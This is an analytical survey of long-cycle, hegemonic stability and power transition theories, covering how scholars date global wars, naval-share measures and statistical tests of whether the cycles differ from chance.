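# Empirical and methodological critiques of long-cycle and hegemonic theories

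## What the theories claim

Long-cycle theory, hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory are theories of international relations about what happens when one state is much stronger than the rest. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published power transition theory in 1958. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger set out the argument behind hegemonic stability theory in a 1973 book on the Great Depression. The political scientist George Modelski presented long-cycle theory at a congress in 1976. Critics have disputed their dates, statistics and predictions.

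A hegemon is a state with far more economic and military power than any other, able to set and enforce international rules. Authors use the word loosely. Goldstein noted in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* (1988) that some mean military and political predominance and others economic predominance. He added that a few apply the term to failed bids for supremacy, such as Napoleon's, whereas most would apply it to Britain, which defeated him. Modelski preferred "world leadership", which sounds more cooperative.

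Whether a country counts as a hegemon depends on the measure used as much as on how the term is defined. Britain in 1880 was plainly the hegemon by trade, but not by output. According to the figures in Krasner (1976), *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, its share of world trade was 2.2 times that of the next country, France, yet its economy was only about four fifths the size of the American one.

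### Long-cycle theory

Modelski argued that a global political system has existed since about 1500, when Portuguese fleets broke into the trade between Europe and Asia, and that one state at a time has kept order in it. In his founding article, *The Long Cycle of Global Politics and the Nation-State* (1978), he named four such states: Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Britain held the position twice, so there are five cycles of roughly a century each.

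In this theory, every cycle opens with a global war, a generation-long conflict that determines the next leading state. Modelski dated these wars to 1494–1517 (won by Portugal), 1579–1609 (the Netherlands), 1688–1713 and 1792–1815 (both Britain) and 1914–1945 (the United States), treating the two world wars as a single conflict. Other scholars give different lists.

In 1978 Modelski divided a cycle into only two phases, but by 1981 he distinguished four, of which the global war is the first. After it comes a phase of "world power", in which the winner dominates and writes the rules. During "delegitimization" other states stop accepting those rules as a matter of course. During "deconcentration" the leader's share of world power shrinks, rivals catch up, and the system drifts towards the next global war. Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, retold the same century as a process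 of collective learning, again in four phases of about a generation each:

- *Agenda-setting.* New problems come up that the old order cannot handle. For the American cycle this phase began in 1850, when the settlement of 1815 was wearing out and industry was spreading beyond Britain.
- *Coalition-building.* States group themselves around rival answers. From 1873 onwards Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed one alliance and France, Russia and Britain another.
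- *Macrodecision.* The coalitions fight it out, as they did from 1914 to 1945.
- *Execution.* The winner carries out its programme. Between 1945 and 1973 the United States did so through the United Nations and the post-war economic institutions.

Navies are especially important in the theory because only a fleet can carry force across oceans, and Modelski reported that after every global war the new leader held at least half of the world's sea power. Leading industries, such as cotton and steam in eighteenth-century Britain, pay for this naval power and draw other countries towards the leader through trade. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, Modelski and Thompson went further and argued that surges of economic innovation, which they linked to global war, determine who leads.

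Modelski also explained why the challengers lost. Spain, France and Germany had large economies and the strongest armies in Europe, but their societies were relatively closed, they attracted few allies overseas, and in wartime their enemies shut them out of the oceans. By comparing them with the leading powers, he derived four conditions for leadership: forces with global reach, a leading economy, an open society and responsiveness to global problems. He called the four necessary and jointly sufficient, a strong claim to base on only five cases, two of which involve the same country.

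Immanuel Wallerstein's neo-Marxist world-system theory covers much of the same history but focuses on production. In this theory, a state is a hegemon for the short time in which its firms outcompete all others in production, commerce and finance at once. It can then largely impose its rules on the other rich states at the core of the capitalist economy. Wallerstein counted only three hegemons: the Netherlands (1625–72), Britain (1815–73) and the United States (1945–67), by the dates Goldstein reported.

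### Hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory claims that an open, stable world economy is most likely, or only possible, when there is a hegemon. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions that start from different premises.

Kindleberger's version treats a stable world economy as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. A small or medium-sized country gains from stability but knows that its own contribution will hardly affect whether stability comes about, so it holds back and hopes that others will act. If every country were this size, they would all hold back and together provide too little stability. A hegemon is big enough to supply stability by its own actions and gains enough from it to want to. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

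Kindleberger argued that the Depression of the 1930s was as severe as it was because Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was not yet willing. The Independent Institute's review of his work listed three duties of the stabilizer: keeping a market open for goods that nobody else will buy in a slump, lending long-term when private lending dries up, and acting as lender of last resort in a panic. Webb and Krasner added managing exchange rates and supplying capital to poorer countries.

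Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin emphasized state power and security. Krasner assumed that governments want four things from trade policy: national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. Free trade serves these goals better in some countries than in others. It raises income nearly everywhere, and proportionally more in small countries. It also unsettles societies, because workers have to leave industries that imports undercut, and this hurts most in small or less developed economies. Its effect on political power depends on who would suffer more if trade stopped. A large, advanced economy depends less on trade and can shift its workers and capital more easily, so it can credibly threaten to close its market.

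Krasner combined these to predict which kinds of world should be open to trade. A rising hegemon wants open trade because it gains on all counts. Small states go along, since they gain a lot of income and have little political power to lose. Medium-sized states are harder to predict. The hegemon can attract them by its example and by access to its market, or press them by withholding grants, but Krasner thought it unlikely to use force except against weaker states. A world of a few very large states at unequal levels of development should be closed, because the less developed ones fear dependence and nobody can force them to open. Krasner thought a world of many small, highly developed states was fairly likely to be open even without a hegemon, although he expected it to have trouble agreeing on a currency.

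The two versions overlap, since Gilpin and Krasner accepted the public-goods argument as far as it went. They differ on whether states share an interest in openness. In Kindleberger's version, all states would be better off in an open economy but fail to organise it. In the security version, a state may refuse an open economy that would make it richer if it would make a dangerous rival richer still. A proof that several states can share the cost of a public good therefore counts against Kindleberger but leaves the security argument largely unaffected. Webb and Krasner observed that later debate concentrated almost entirely on the public-goods version.

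Much of what a hegemon sets up consists of international regimes, the rules, norms and procedures that states follow in one area, such as trade or money. The rules of the World Trade Organization and those for international post are both regimes. Regimes matter for the theory because they may survive the state that sponsored them. Robert Keohane built the best-known alternative to hegemonic stability theory on that possibility, and Modelski took a similar view in *Long Cycles and International Regimes*, an essay for E-International Relations. He wrote that regimes had outlasted their sponsors before, and he expected routine cooperation to continue while leadership waned, with leaders needed mainly in crises.

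### Power transition theory

Organski studied war, and the challenger as much as the leader. He pictured states as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top that creates and maintains an international order. Because economies grow at different speeds, new powers keep rising. According to the summary published by E-International Relations, the risk of war is highest when a dissatisfied rising power has drawn level with the declining dominant power or overtaken it. Dissatisfaction and parity have to coincide, because a rising state content with the existing order has little reason to fight over it, and a weak state that resents the order lacks the means. Organski thought peace was safest when the dominant state was far ahead. This contradicts the older balance-of-power theory, in which an even distribution of strength keeps the peace because nobody can expect an easy victory.

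Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traced the idea of hegemonic war to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. Gilpin counted Organski's theory, Modelski's and his own as variations on that idea. He wrote that most wars grow out of distrust and escalation and have nothing to do with the ranking of states. Even for the great wars that do reorder the ranking, he called the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause.

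### Causes and effects

These theories differ in their proposed causes and in what they are meant to explain. Because they all concern dominant states, readers can easily mistake a test of one for a test of all.

| Theory | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-cycle theory | One state's share of naval power and its lead in new industries | Global war as the lead erodes, then a new leader |
| Hegemonic stability theory, public-goods version | One state's economic weight and its willingness to bear costs | Monetary and financial stability, open markets in a slump |
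| Hegemonic stability theory, state-power version | One state's share of output and trade, and its level of development | Open trade: lower tariffs, more trade relative to output, less trade inside regional blocs |
| Power transition theory | The rate at which a dissatisfied state catches up | Major war between challenger and dominant state |
| World-system theory | A simultaneous lead in production, commerce and finance | Freer trade and looser control of colonies |

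If trade kept growing while the strongest state's share of world output fell, that would be a problem for Krasner's argument but would have no bearing on whether global wars come once a century. Similarly, a finding that rivals of equal strength fight more often would support Organski without showing that the world economy needs a lender of last resort. Modelski himself thought the claim that order requires a dominant state was "too expansive a view" because it generalised from the British and American cases alone.

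Even the effects predicted by hegemonic stability theory can diverge. In the 1880s and 1890s Germany, France, Russia and Italy all raised their tariffs, yet, as Krasner pointed out, the international monetary system centred on London held up. Stability in those years therefore declined if measured by tariffs, but not if measured by exchange rates.

### Strong and weak claims, explanations and forecasts

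Each theory also has a strong and a weak form, and authors shift between the two. The strong form is that an open and stable economy requires a hegemon. Kindleberger's remark about the one stabilizer is an example. The weak form is that a hegemon helps. Krasner himself wrote that openness is "most likely" while a hegemon is rising, but the editors who later abridged his article for a textbook told students that he considered hegemony "necessary for the creation and continuance of free trade".

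A single long period of open trade without a hegemon would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. To test the weak claim, we would have to compare many periods with and without a hegemon, and there have been too few since 1800.

Explaining the past is also different from forecasting. By the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had all concluded that the United States was no longer a hegemon, or was fast ceasing to be one, and all three predicted a more closed and unstable world economy. Such a prediction combines a theory of what hegemons do with a judgement about where American power was heading, and either can be wrong. Webb and Krasner later found that the American share of the output of the OECD, the club of rich market economies, had fallen from about 58 per cent in 1953 to 39 per cent in 1975 and then stayed near 40. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner had described the trend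 correctly up to their own day but wrongly expected it to continue. A failed forecast of decline therefore need not refute the theory behind it. This defence is fair but rather convenient, because a defender can rescue almost any theory by revising the judgement about power after the event.

Modelski's calendar is an unusually definite forecast. In his 1995 table, the next macrodecision starts in 2026 and the next phase of execution in 2050. But he thought democracies might invent a peaceful way to choose a leader, so the macrodecision need not be a war, which makes the date much harder to prove wrong.

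### Why people use them

The theories reduce five centuries of wars, treaties and tariffs to a few quantities that one can look up, and they offer some idea of what comes next. Schweller's *Broken Cycle* (2026) still builds on this pattern of dominance, rivalry and war, and its publisher, in a description reprinted by Progressive Geographies in *Randall L. Schweller, Broken Cycle* (2026), promises a framework for anticipating the emerging world. The theories also attract people who think about artificial intelligence. Modelski called the location of future lead industries a "leading indicator" of world power, so anyone who takes AI to be the next lead industry can read a national lead in AI as the start of a new cycle. Others fear that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, and past hegemons are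 the nearest precedents they can find. Modelski had already imagined a similar advantage in space, where he thought one state might gain a monopoly of power in the twenty-first century and deny its opponents the use of their satellites.

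## How the cycles are dated

A periodization divides history into periods with stated start and end dates. These dates matter a great deal in long-cycle theory because the dated cycles are themselves the evidence. Changing the dates changes the number of cycles, their length and the predicted decade of the next global war. Most other periodizations are conveniences, and it matters little, for example, whether the Middle Ages ended in 1453 or 1492.

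### Three decisions

To date a cycle, a scholar has to decide which states led the world, which wars count, and when those wars began and ended.

The choice of leading state depends on the measure. Goldstein, in *Continuity and Change* (1988), cited the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked, in which the Netherlands led until the 1780s, Britain until about 1890 and the United States after that. Modelski used sea power and judged that Britain had taken over from the Netherlands by 1713. The two measures give different leaders for most of the eighteenth century. Maddison estimated that in 1785 an hour of work still produced slightly more in the Netherlands than in Britain, 33 cents' worth of output against 32 in 1970 dollars.

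Scholars can use either size or consequences to decide which wars mark a cycle. Their lists will differ depending on whether they count deaths, count the great powers involved, or ask whether the ranking of states changed.

Even when scholars agree on which war to count, they may date it differently. Arnold Toynbee, the British historian, began the war between Spain and the Dutch in 1568, when the revolt broke out. Modelski began it in 1579. Thompson (1992), in *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition*, began it in 1585, by which time other states had joined in. *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, by Rasler and Thompson, later moved the start back to 1580. The earliest and latest of these dates are 17 years apart, and by Modelski's dating the whole war lasted only 30 years.

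The end of a period of leadership is no easier to date. Wallerstein thought American hegemony ended in 1967. Bousquet, a member of his own research group, thought it had reached maturity only in 1960 and had not yet begun to decline.

Each decision also constrains the others. Someone who believes the Dutch succeeded the Portuguese will look for a decisive war around 1600, whereas someone who considers the Thirty Years' War decisive will place the height of Dutch power around the mid-seventeenth century.

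### The rival lists

Modelski inherited much of his dating from earlier scholars. Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 1* traced it back to Quincy Wright, an American scholar of war who observed in 1942 that major wars had clustered roughly every fifty years and that every other cluster was more severe. The German historian Ludwig Dehio published a similar scheme in 1948, based on four failed attempts to dominate Europe: one by Spain, two by France and one by Germany. In 1954 Toynbee turned Wright's severe clusters into cycles of about 115 years, each beginning with a "general war".

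Three of Modelski's five global wars begin in the same year as Toynbee's general wars, and three end in the same year. Toynbee thought that people who had lived through a great war would not risk another, and that the memory took four generations to fade enough for a new one. Modelski instead attributed the cycle to the rise and decline of naval and economic leaders. These two very different theories fit nearly the same dates, which suggests that the dates came before the explanations.

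Other scholars produced quite different lists. Wallerstein recognised three world wars, each about thirty years long, fought mainly on land and involving almost all the major military powers. Goldstein largely adopted Wallerstein's dates. The political scientist Jack Levy listed ten general wars in a 1985 article, *Theories of General War*. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reprinted his dates. His list is longer because he counted wars in which most great powers took part and casualties were heavy, whether or not a new leader emerged.

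| Wars | Toynbee | Modelski | Wallerstein, Goldstein | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian wars | 1494–1525 | 1494–1517 | – | – |
| Spain against the Dutch and English | 1568–1609 | 1579–1609 | – | 1585–1609 |
| Thirty Years' War | – | – | 1618–48 | 1618–48 |
| Wars of Louis XIV | 1672–1713 | 1688–1713 | – | 1672–78, 1688–97, 1701–13 |
| Austrian Succession, Seven Years' War | – | – | – | 1739–48, 1755–63 |
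| French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars | 1792–1815 | 1792–1815 | 1792–1815 (Goldstein: from 1793) | 1792–1815 |
| World wars | 1914–18 | 1914–45 | 1914–45 | 1914–18, 1939–45 |

The war period that ended at Waterloo is the only one on which practically everyone agrees. Gilpin is hard to place in the table because his theory has no fixed cycle. He treated the two world wars as one war, and Thompson listed him among the scholars who attach great importance to the Thirty Years' War.

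Scholars who agree on a list of wars may still define "leading power" differently. Levy used the term for the state that threatened to dominate the European continent, while Modelski used it for the head of the coalition that stopped that state. Goldstein thought Levy's rejection of Modelski's theory came partly from this difference in vocabulary. The difference also reflects a real disagreement about whether the important struggle took place in Europe or on the oceans.

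In *Continuity and Change*, Goldstein defended a three-war scheme by arguing that the three wars were the deadliest of the past five centuries, that they coincided with the highest peaks in wheat prices, and that each ended in a settlement that reordered the great powers: Westphalia in 1648, Vienna in 1815 and the arrangements of 1945. They also matched the changes in economic leadership that Maddison had found.

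Goldstein's scheme also involves judgement. He supported it with the political scientist Charles Doran's list of drives for supremacy, but set aside the War of the Spanish Succession, which Doran had included. He conceded that Dutch military hegemony was "quite short-lived" and that it was unclear who, if anyone, was hegemon before 1648. His cycle of about 150 years is based on two complete intervals, from 1648 to 1815 and from 1815 to 1945. He acknowledged that it did not seem possible to analyse hegemony cycles statistically, and presented his dates as a historical interpretation.

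### The hard cases

The Thirty Years' War makes the biggest difference to the count. Goldstein put its battle deaths at 2.1 million, compared with 2.5 million for the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and 21 million for the two world wars. The next deadliest, the War of the Spanish Succession, killed 1.2 million. Modelski nevertheless left the Thirty Years' War out. In the version of his calendar that Rasler and Thompson printed, the Netherlands was in its phase of world power from 1609 to 1640. The theory predicts relatively little conflict in that phase, but 22 of the war's 30 years fall within it.

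Long-cycle theorists reply that their theory covers the management of long-distance trade and the fleets that protect it, not every large war. Rasler and Thompson wrote that they were more interested in how a war affected the concentration of power than in how lethal it was. By that standard, omitting the Thirty Years' War is consistent, because the Dutch already had the strongest navy when it began and the war did not end their lead. But this reply narrows the theory considerably. Its proponents can no longer claim that it explains when the most destructive wars happen, only when naval leadership changes hands or revives.

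The Seven Years' War raises a similar problem in reverse, because it was largely a contest over trade and colonies, with Britain fighting France in America and Asia as well as in Europe. Goldstein remarked that a literal reading of "global war" would have to include it, and he estimated its battle deaths at a million. Rasler and Thompson left it out because they thought that France had been growing weaker since its naval defeat in 1692 and that the fighting therefore never became a full struggle for supremacy. They made this judgement about the seriousness of the French challenge knowing that France had lost.

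Modelski included the wars of 1792–1815 as the opening of Britain's second cycle, although Britain led both before and after them. Britain's leadership before and after the Seven Years' War therefore does not by itself explain why he left that war out. Goldstein concluded that there had been only three changes of world leadership since the sixteenth century, and that Modelski had in effect conceded this by placing two British cycles in a row.

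In 1979 Wallerstein and Terence Hopkins tried to build hegemonic cycles out of pairs of economic waves, much as Modelski did, but one complete cycle, from 1672 to 1798, had no hegemon. Modelski assigned nearly the same period to Britain. Wallerstein later dropped the paired waves and kept only the three hegemonies.

The double term affects forecasts as well as the count. Modelski declined to say whether one term or two was normal for a world leader. If a leader can succeed itself, the theory is consistent with a global war that keeps the same state on top as well as one that brings a new state to the top, and a second American cycle could follow the first.

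Modelski also combined some wars and cut others short. He treated the two world wars as one, although 21 years of peace between the great powers separated them. He ended his first global war in 1517, although fighting in Italy resumed in 1521 and some historians extend the Italian wars to 1559. A rationale for joining the world wars is that the First weakened Britain but the United States declined to take its place, so the question of leadership stayed open until the Second. Wallerstein and Gilpin also joined them, while Levy counted them separately. Toynbee, whose cycle did not allow for a second general war so soon, called the war of 1939–45 a supplementary one, but admitted in a footnote that it looked like a general war breaking out again.

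The choice of Portugal over Spain may most surprise a general reader. Spain had the stronger army and an American empire, and in 1580 it took over Portugal. Dehio thought Portugal could never be secure with Spain next door and compared its glory to a meteor. Modelski answered that Portugal had taken the most important part of the existing world trading system, the route to Asia, while Spain "operated on the fringes". Thompson added that if Portugal had been subordinate to Spain before 1580, it would be hard to explain why Spain struggled to break into the Asian spice trade, or why the two empires remained separate even during the sixty years when one king ruled both.

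These are good arguments for Portugal's independence, but they do less to show that it led the world. The first global war consists of campaigns in Italy and in the Indian Ocean, and Rasler and Thompson themselves described Spain as France's main opponent in Italy. Thompson agreed with Dehio that Portugal never acted as a sea power helping to stop the strongest state on the continent, as the Netherlands, Britain and the United States later did. Since that role is central to the theory's account of global war, the first of the five cases differs from the other four in an important respect.

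### Goldstein's objections to the mechanism

Dates that involve judgement are more convincing if there is an independent reason to expect a cycle of that length. Modelski proposed such a reason in 1981 by linking his cycle to long waves, which the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff had made well known in the 1920s. Each wave lasts about fifty years and consists of an upswing, when growth is faster or prices rise, and a downswing, when growth is slower or prices fall. Modelski argued that societies have limited resources for innovation, so they alternate between political innovation during upswings and economic innovation during downswings. In his account, two long waves make one leadership cycle, with the global war in the first upswing and the period of world power in the downswing that follows.

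In *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* Goldstein raised four objections to this scheme:

- *The evidence.* Modelski showed that political innovations came at the right times by using a list of innovations that he had selected himself.
- *The dates of the waves.* After 1890 his long waves run opposite to those of most other scholars. They usually treat the years between about 1914–20 and 1940–48 as a downswing and the post-war boom as an upswing. Modelski treated 1913–46 as a single upswing, with the Depression as an interlude, and 1946–73 as a downswing, on the ground that prices rose slowly.
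- *The number of waves.* Modelski never explained why a leadership cycle should contain two long waves and not one or three. He said only that the global wars were the main pulse of the system and that the upswings in between served as a "mid-course correction".
- *The change of theory.* By 1984 he had concluded that the political and economic processes had different periods and should be kept apart.

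The objection about wave dates is the most damaging, because the theory depends on its unusual dates. It requires global wars to fall in upswings, but on the usual dates, much of the period from 1914 to 1945 was a downswing, so the best documented of the five cases would contradict the theory.

In 1984 Modelski dropped a link that the data did not support, which is what critics ask scholars to do. But without that link, for a time his theory had no mechanism to explain why cycles should last about a century.

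Rasler and Thompson later wrote that each leading economy has two bursts of innovation with a war in between. The first burst creates a surplus that pays for a navy, which helps win the war, and victory creates the conditions for the second burst. Portugal's bursts were African gold and then Asian spices. In the United States, the first burst was in steel, chemicals and electrical goods, and the second was in aircraft, cars and electronics. Each burst affects the economy for 40 to 60 years.

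This answers Goldstein's question about why the waves come in pairs. But his complaint about self-selected evidence still applies, because a scholar has to decide which industries count as leading in each century. For the first British cycle, the list names products from the West Indies in the late seventeenth century and trade with Asia and America in the eighteenth. Someone who thought Britain had only one cycle could easily leave these out and begin with cotton and iron.

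Rasler and Thompson acknowledged other substantive critics, including Richard Rosecrance, who reviewed long-cycle theory in the journal *International Organization* in 1987. They referred readers to earlier replies instead of answering each objection. They called the search for strict periodicities misdirected because "no one really argues a case for strict periodicity". This is hard to reconcile with Modelski, who suggested that the long cycle could be seen as a calendar of world politics and dated even its future phases to single years. Rasler and Thompson's own table starts the next global war phase in 2030, four years later than Modelski's does.

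### The naval rule

The best answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that Modelski and Thompson adopted a measurable rule for leadership and collected the data to apply it. As Rasler and Thompson described the rule, a state is a global power if it has at least 10 per cent of the global powers' combined naval strength and uses its fleet beyond its own region. A global power becomes a world power, the theory's term for the leading state, when its share reaches about 50 per cent. Nine states have qualified as global powers since 1494, and four of those as world powers.

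Warships changed so much over five centuries that the researchers had to change what they counted:

- From 1494 to 1654 they counted armed sailing ships that belonged to the state and could cross an ocean.
- From 1655 to 1860 they counted ships of the line, the large warships that fought in the main battle line. The minimum armament rose in steps from 30 guns to 60.
- From 1861 to 1945 they counted first-class battleships. For 1816 to 1945 they also combined the ship counts with naval spending, at equal weight, to smooth out abrupt changes in technology.
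- From 1946 they counted large aircraft carriers, and after 1960 they added nuclear attack submarines and nuclear missiles carried at sea.

These changes are sensible, but each one affects the shares. Counting only state-owned ships leaves out armed merchantmen, and raising the minimum number of guns removes navies that relied on medium-sized ships. The counts are still a large improvement on impressions of greatness, because another scholar can check them, dispute a particular ship type or try a different threshold, as Gerald Silverberg later did.

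In 1984, Thompson published a list of the years in which one state held more than half of the total. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reprinted the list, and the table below shows it alongside Modelski's wars.

| World power | Global war | Years above half of naval strength |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1494–1517 | 1502–44 |
| Netherlands | 1579–1609 | 1608–19 and eight scattered years up to 1642 |
| Britain, first cycle | 1688–1713 | 1719–23 |
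| Britain, second cycle | 1792–1815 | 1809–12, 1814–34 and ten scattered years up to 1890 |
| United States | 1914–45 | Reached in 1944 |

The figures support the theory. Only the four states on Modelski's list ever passed the threshold, each time during a global war or within a few years of its end. The figures also support counting Britain twice, because no state held more than half between 1723 and 1809.

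Other entries fit less well. Britain's first term as world power covers five years. England overtook the Netherlands at sea in 1676, twelve years before the war that was supposed to settle which of them would lead, although Rasler and Thompson wrote that the change in status took place during the war. The Netherlands last held half of the total in 1642, more than forty years before its cycle ended.

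Modelski and Thompson had a list of leaders before they applied the threshold to their naval data. Modelski published the list in 1978, Thompson's yearly figures date from 1984, and the two men published their full collection of naval data in 1988. Because they already knew which states the threshold was supposed to pick out, its success in doing so is weaker evidence than it would be if they had set the threshold before making the list.

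This does not mean that they tuned the threshold to fit. Half is a natural choice, and a lower threshold would have helped them in the most doubtful case, Britain's first term. Britain's share averaged 47.2 per cent from 1714 to 1750, so a threshold of 45 per cent would have made that term look much more solid. The ship counts are therefore best seen as a test that the list of leaders could have failed but passed, apart from the weak British result.

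The rule identifies which state led at sea and when, but not which conflicts were global wars or when they started. Rasler and Thompson identified global wars by their outcome, counting only conflicts "that lead to a new phase of significant reconcentration", meaning that one state again gathers a dominant share of naval and economic power. If global wars are defined this way, the claim that every global war produces a leader is true by definition and cannot count as a finding. A war that killed tens of millions but left no navy dominant would not qualify as a global war. The theory can still be wrong about what precedes such wars, for instance if they broke out while one state's naval lead was at its height.

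Researchers can select wars by a rule that doesn't depend on who won or what happened afterwards. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy, 1994), for example, includes a war if at least one great power fought on each side and battle deaths averaged at least 1,000 a year. Its definition of a great power and the figure of 1,000 are open to dispute.

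## Whether the cycles can be told from chance

Even if great wars broke out at random, the record would contain some long periods of peace and some clusters of fighting. Long-cycle theorists make the stronger claim that global wars come at roughly even intervals. The simplest test of this claim uses only the wars' start dates.

### The gaps between the wars

Modelski's five global wars began in 1494, 1579, 1688, 1792 and 1914, so the gaps between them are 85, 109, 104 and 122 years. The mean gap is 105 years, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps typically differ from the mean, is about 15 years. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is therefore 0.15. A perfectly regular cycle would have a ratio of 0. If wars arrived at random, the ratio would be close to 1 in a long record and usually a little lower in a short one. Four random gaps would be as evenly sized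 as Modelski's only about once in 300 tries.

Modelski's list is much too regular to be an accident, assuming that his choice of wars had nothing to do with their spacing. Levy's ten general wars began in 1585, 1618, 1672, 1688, 1701, 1739, 1755, 1792, 1914 and 1939. Their gaps run from 13 to 122 years, with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 34. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.86, about what random timing would produce.

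The table shows how the ratio depends on which wars one counts. The row on battle deaths uses Levy's figures, which Goldstein reprinted in *Data Analysis 3*. It counts the Thirty Years' War as one war and the wars of 1792–1815 as another.

| Wars counted | Number of wars | Mean gap (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelski's five global wars | 5 | 105 | 0.15 |
| Modelski's five plus the Thirty Years' War | 6 | 84 | 0.38 |
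| Modelski's list with the world wars counted separately | 6 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Modelski's list with separate world wars, the Thirty Years' War and the Seven Years' War | 8 | 64 | 0.53 |
| Great power wars with at least 500,000 battle deaths | 8 | 47 | 0.83 |
| Levy's ten general wars | 10 | 39 | 0.86 |

Counting the two world wars separately nearly triples Modelski's ratio, because joining wars that lie close together removes the short gaps common in random series. Long-cycle theorists have their own reasons for joining the world wars, but their definition of a global war also builds in some of the regularity. Such a war has to produce a new phase of leadership, and a state can hardly rise to leadership and lose it again within 25 years, so short gaps are almost impossible.

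Reversing all three disputed decisions does not remove the regularity altogether. The ratio is still only 0.53, and random timing would produce gaps this even about once in twenty tries. Levy's list is also less clearly random than it looks, because its high ratio depends heavily on the long interval between 1792 and 1914. Without that interval, the ratio falls to 0.49.

This is the small-N problem, the difficulty of testing a general claim on a handful of cases. With only four or nine gaps, one decision about a single war can change the result. The problem affects forecasts even more. Even if Modelski's five dates are exactly right and the cycle is real, there are only four past gaps from which to forecast. Adding 105 years to 1914 puts the start of the next global war in 2019, but the usual 95 per cent range around that date runs from about 1964 to 2074.

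Researchers who include more wars still have to choose a data set. Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, found that the leading data sets correlate poorly with one another and urged caution in choosing between them.

### How spectral analysis works

Start dates say nothing about how large a war was or how power shifted between wars. Spectral analysis uses this information. It is a statistical method that splits a time series into frequencies to see whether any cycle length stands out, and it works in steps:

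1. Take a series with one value for each year, such as battle deaths or a navy's share of the world's warships, and remove any long-run trend.
2. Compare the series with a smooth, regular wave of a chosen length, say 100 years, and calculate how much of the variation in the series that wave accounts for.
3. Repeat this for waves of many other lengths.
4. Plot the results as a curve, called the spectrum. A genuine cycle appears as a narrow peak that stands well above its neighbours.
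5. Work out how high the peaks would be in a random series, and ignore any that are no higher.

The last step depends on the kind of random series assumed. Throws of a die are independent, so a high throw doesn't make the next one any more or less likely to be high. Most historical quantities are persistent, meaning that this year's value is close to last year's. A navy takes decades to build and its ships last for decades, so one lucky or unlucky decade affects a country's share of naval power long afterwards. In such a series, random events add up to long rises and declines.

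In an example from outside politics, the hydrologist Harold Hurst showed in 1951 that the Nile's high and low years cluster without forming a cycle. Years of high flow follow one another far more often than they would by chance, as do years of low flow, much like the seven years of plenty and seven of famine that Joseph foresees in the Bible. Engineers need to know this to build a safe dam, but they cannot use it to predict when the next run of low years will begin.

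### Beck's argument

The political scientist Nathaniel Beck applied this reasoning to theories of war in *The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations* (1991). *When is a Wave a Wave?* (2005), by the economist Silverberg, summarises the argument that anyone can divide a random series with a stable average into periods above and below it. The persistence of random events is enough to produce such periods, so their existence is not evidence of a mechanism that makes them recur.

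Goldstein claimed that battle deaths in great power wars from 1495 to 1975 follow a cycle of about fifty years, which is distinct from Modelski's cycle of about a century. Beck ran a spectral analysis on Goldstein's series and found no strong cycle of any length. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares (2011), in *Cycles in Politics*, quoted Beck's conclusion that after such a result "we would normally conclude that a cycle does not exist".

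Conybeare (1990) had reached the same result a year earlier in *A random walk down the road to war*, using 481 years of data on war and prices. He described war as a random walk, in which each year's value equals the previous year's plus an unpredictable change.

Beck warned that the data do not fully suit spectral analysis, which assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. After 1815, great power wars became rarer and deadlier. A strict test would split the series at that date, but the later part would cover only 160 years, enough for about three fifty-year cycles.

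Some weak statistical evidence also supported Goldstein. He compared the series with a copy of itself shifted by a given number of years, and found that the match improved when the shift was between 50 and 60 years. Depending on how he set up the calculation, this result just reached or just missed the usual 5 per cent level of significance. When he used only the data since 1815, the fifty-year cycle was absent. A weak 26-year cycle appeared instead, which he attributed entirely to the Second World War following the First.

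### Goldstein's reply

Goldstein thought that Beck had used the wrong standard. In his 1988 book, Goldstein had already separated two meanings of "cycle": a fixed number of years, and a sequence of events that repeats at its own pace. In *Defining Long Cycles*, he called the second kind of timing "cycle time". He borrowed comparisons from Trotsky, who had likened long economic cycles to a heartbeat, and Wallerstein, who had likened social cycles to breathing. Breathing is still a cycle even though breaths differ in length.

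Goldstein conceded that a cycle in a single series can't be distinguished from random ups and downs unless its timing is regular. He therefore relied on agreement among many series, collecting 55 economic series, mostly of prices, and comparing them with the war data. Since 1495, average yearly battle deaths in great power wars had been more than four times as high during the upswings of his long waves as during the downswings. The number of wars hardly differed, with 31 in upswings and 27 in downswings, so the waves were related to the size of wars, not their frequency.

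Irregular wars could also produce this striking pattern. Goldstein dated his upswings largely by prices, and he wrote in *A War-Economy Theory of the Long Wave* that the inflation caused by recurrent wars largely explains the long waves in prices. If so, a major war will tend to fall near the end of a price upswing no matter when it breaks out. Silverberg pointed out more generally that two series can be strongly related without either being cyclical. In an earlier study, he and a colleague simulated an economy in which innovations arrived at random. The economy smoothed these into long rises and declines, so innovation appeared to follow a long wave.

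Silverberg's main objection was that Goldstein's definition allows a cycle to last any length of time, so almost any random process would count as one. He thought cycle time could be tested only if its advocates supplied a rule for converting calendar years into cycle time. Goldstein offered no such rule. The eight complete war cycles in his table last between 28 and 65 years, and he identified their peaks partly by looking at a graph. He excluded wars against the Ottoman Empire when choosing the early peaks, and conceded that those peaks were weak.

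The comparison with a heartbeat also helps Goldstein less than it seems to. A doctor can record thousands of beats and measure the electrical signal that sets off each one, but scholars of world politics have about ten cycles at most to study, and they disagree about what sets them off.

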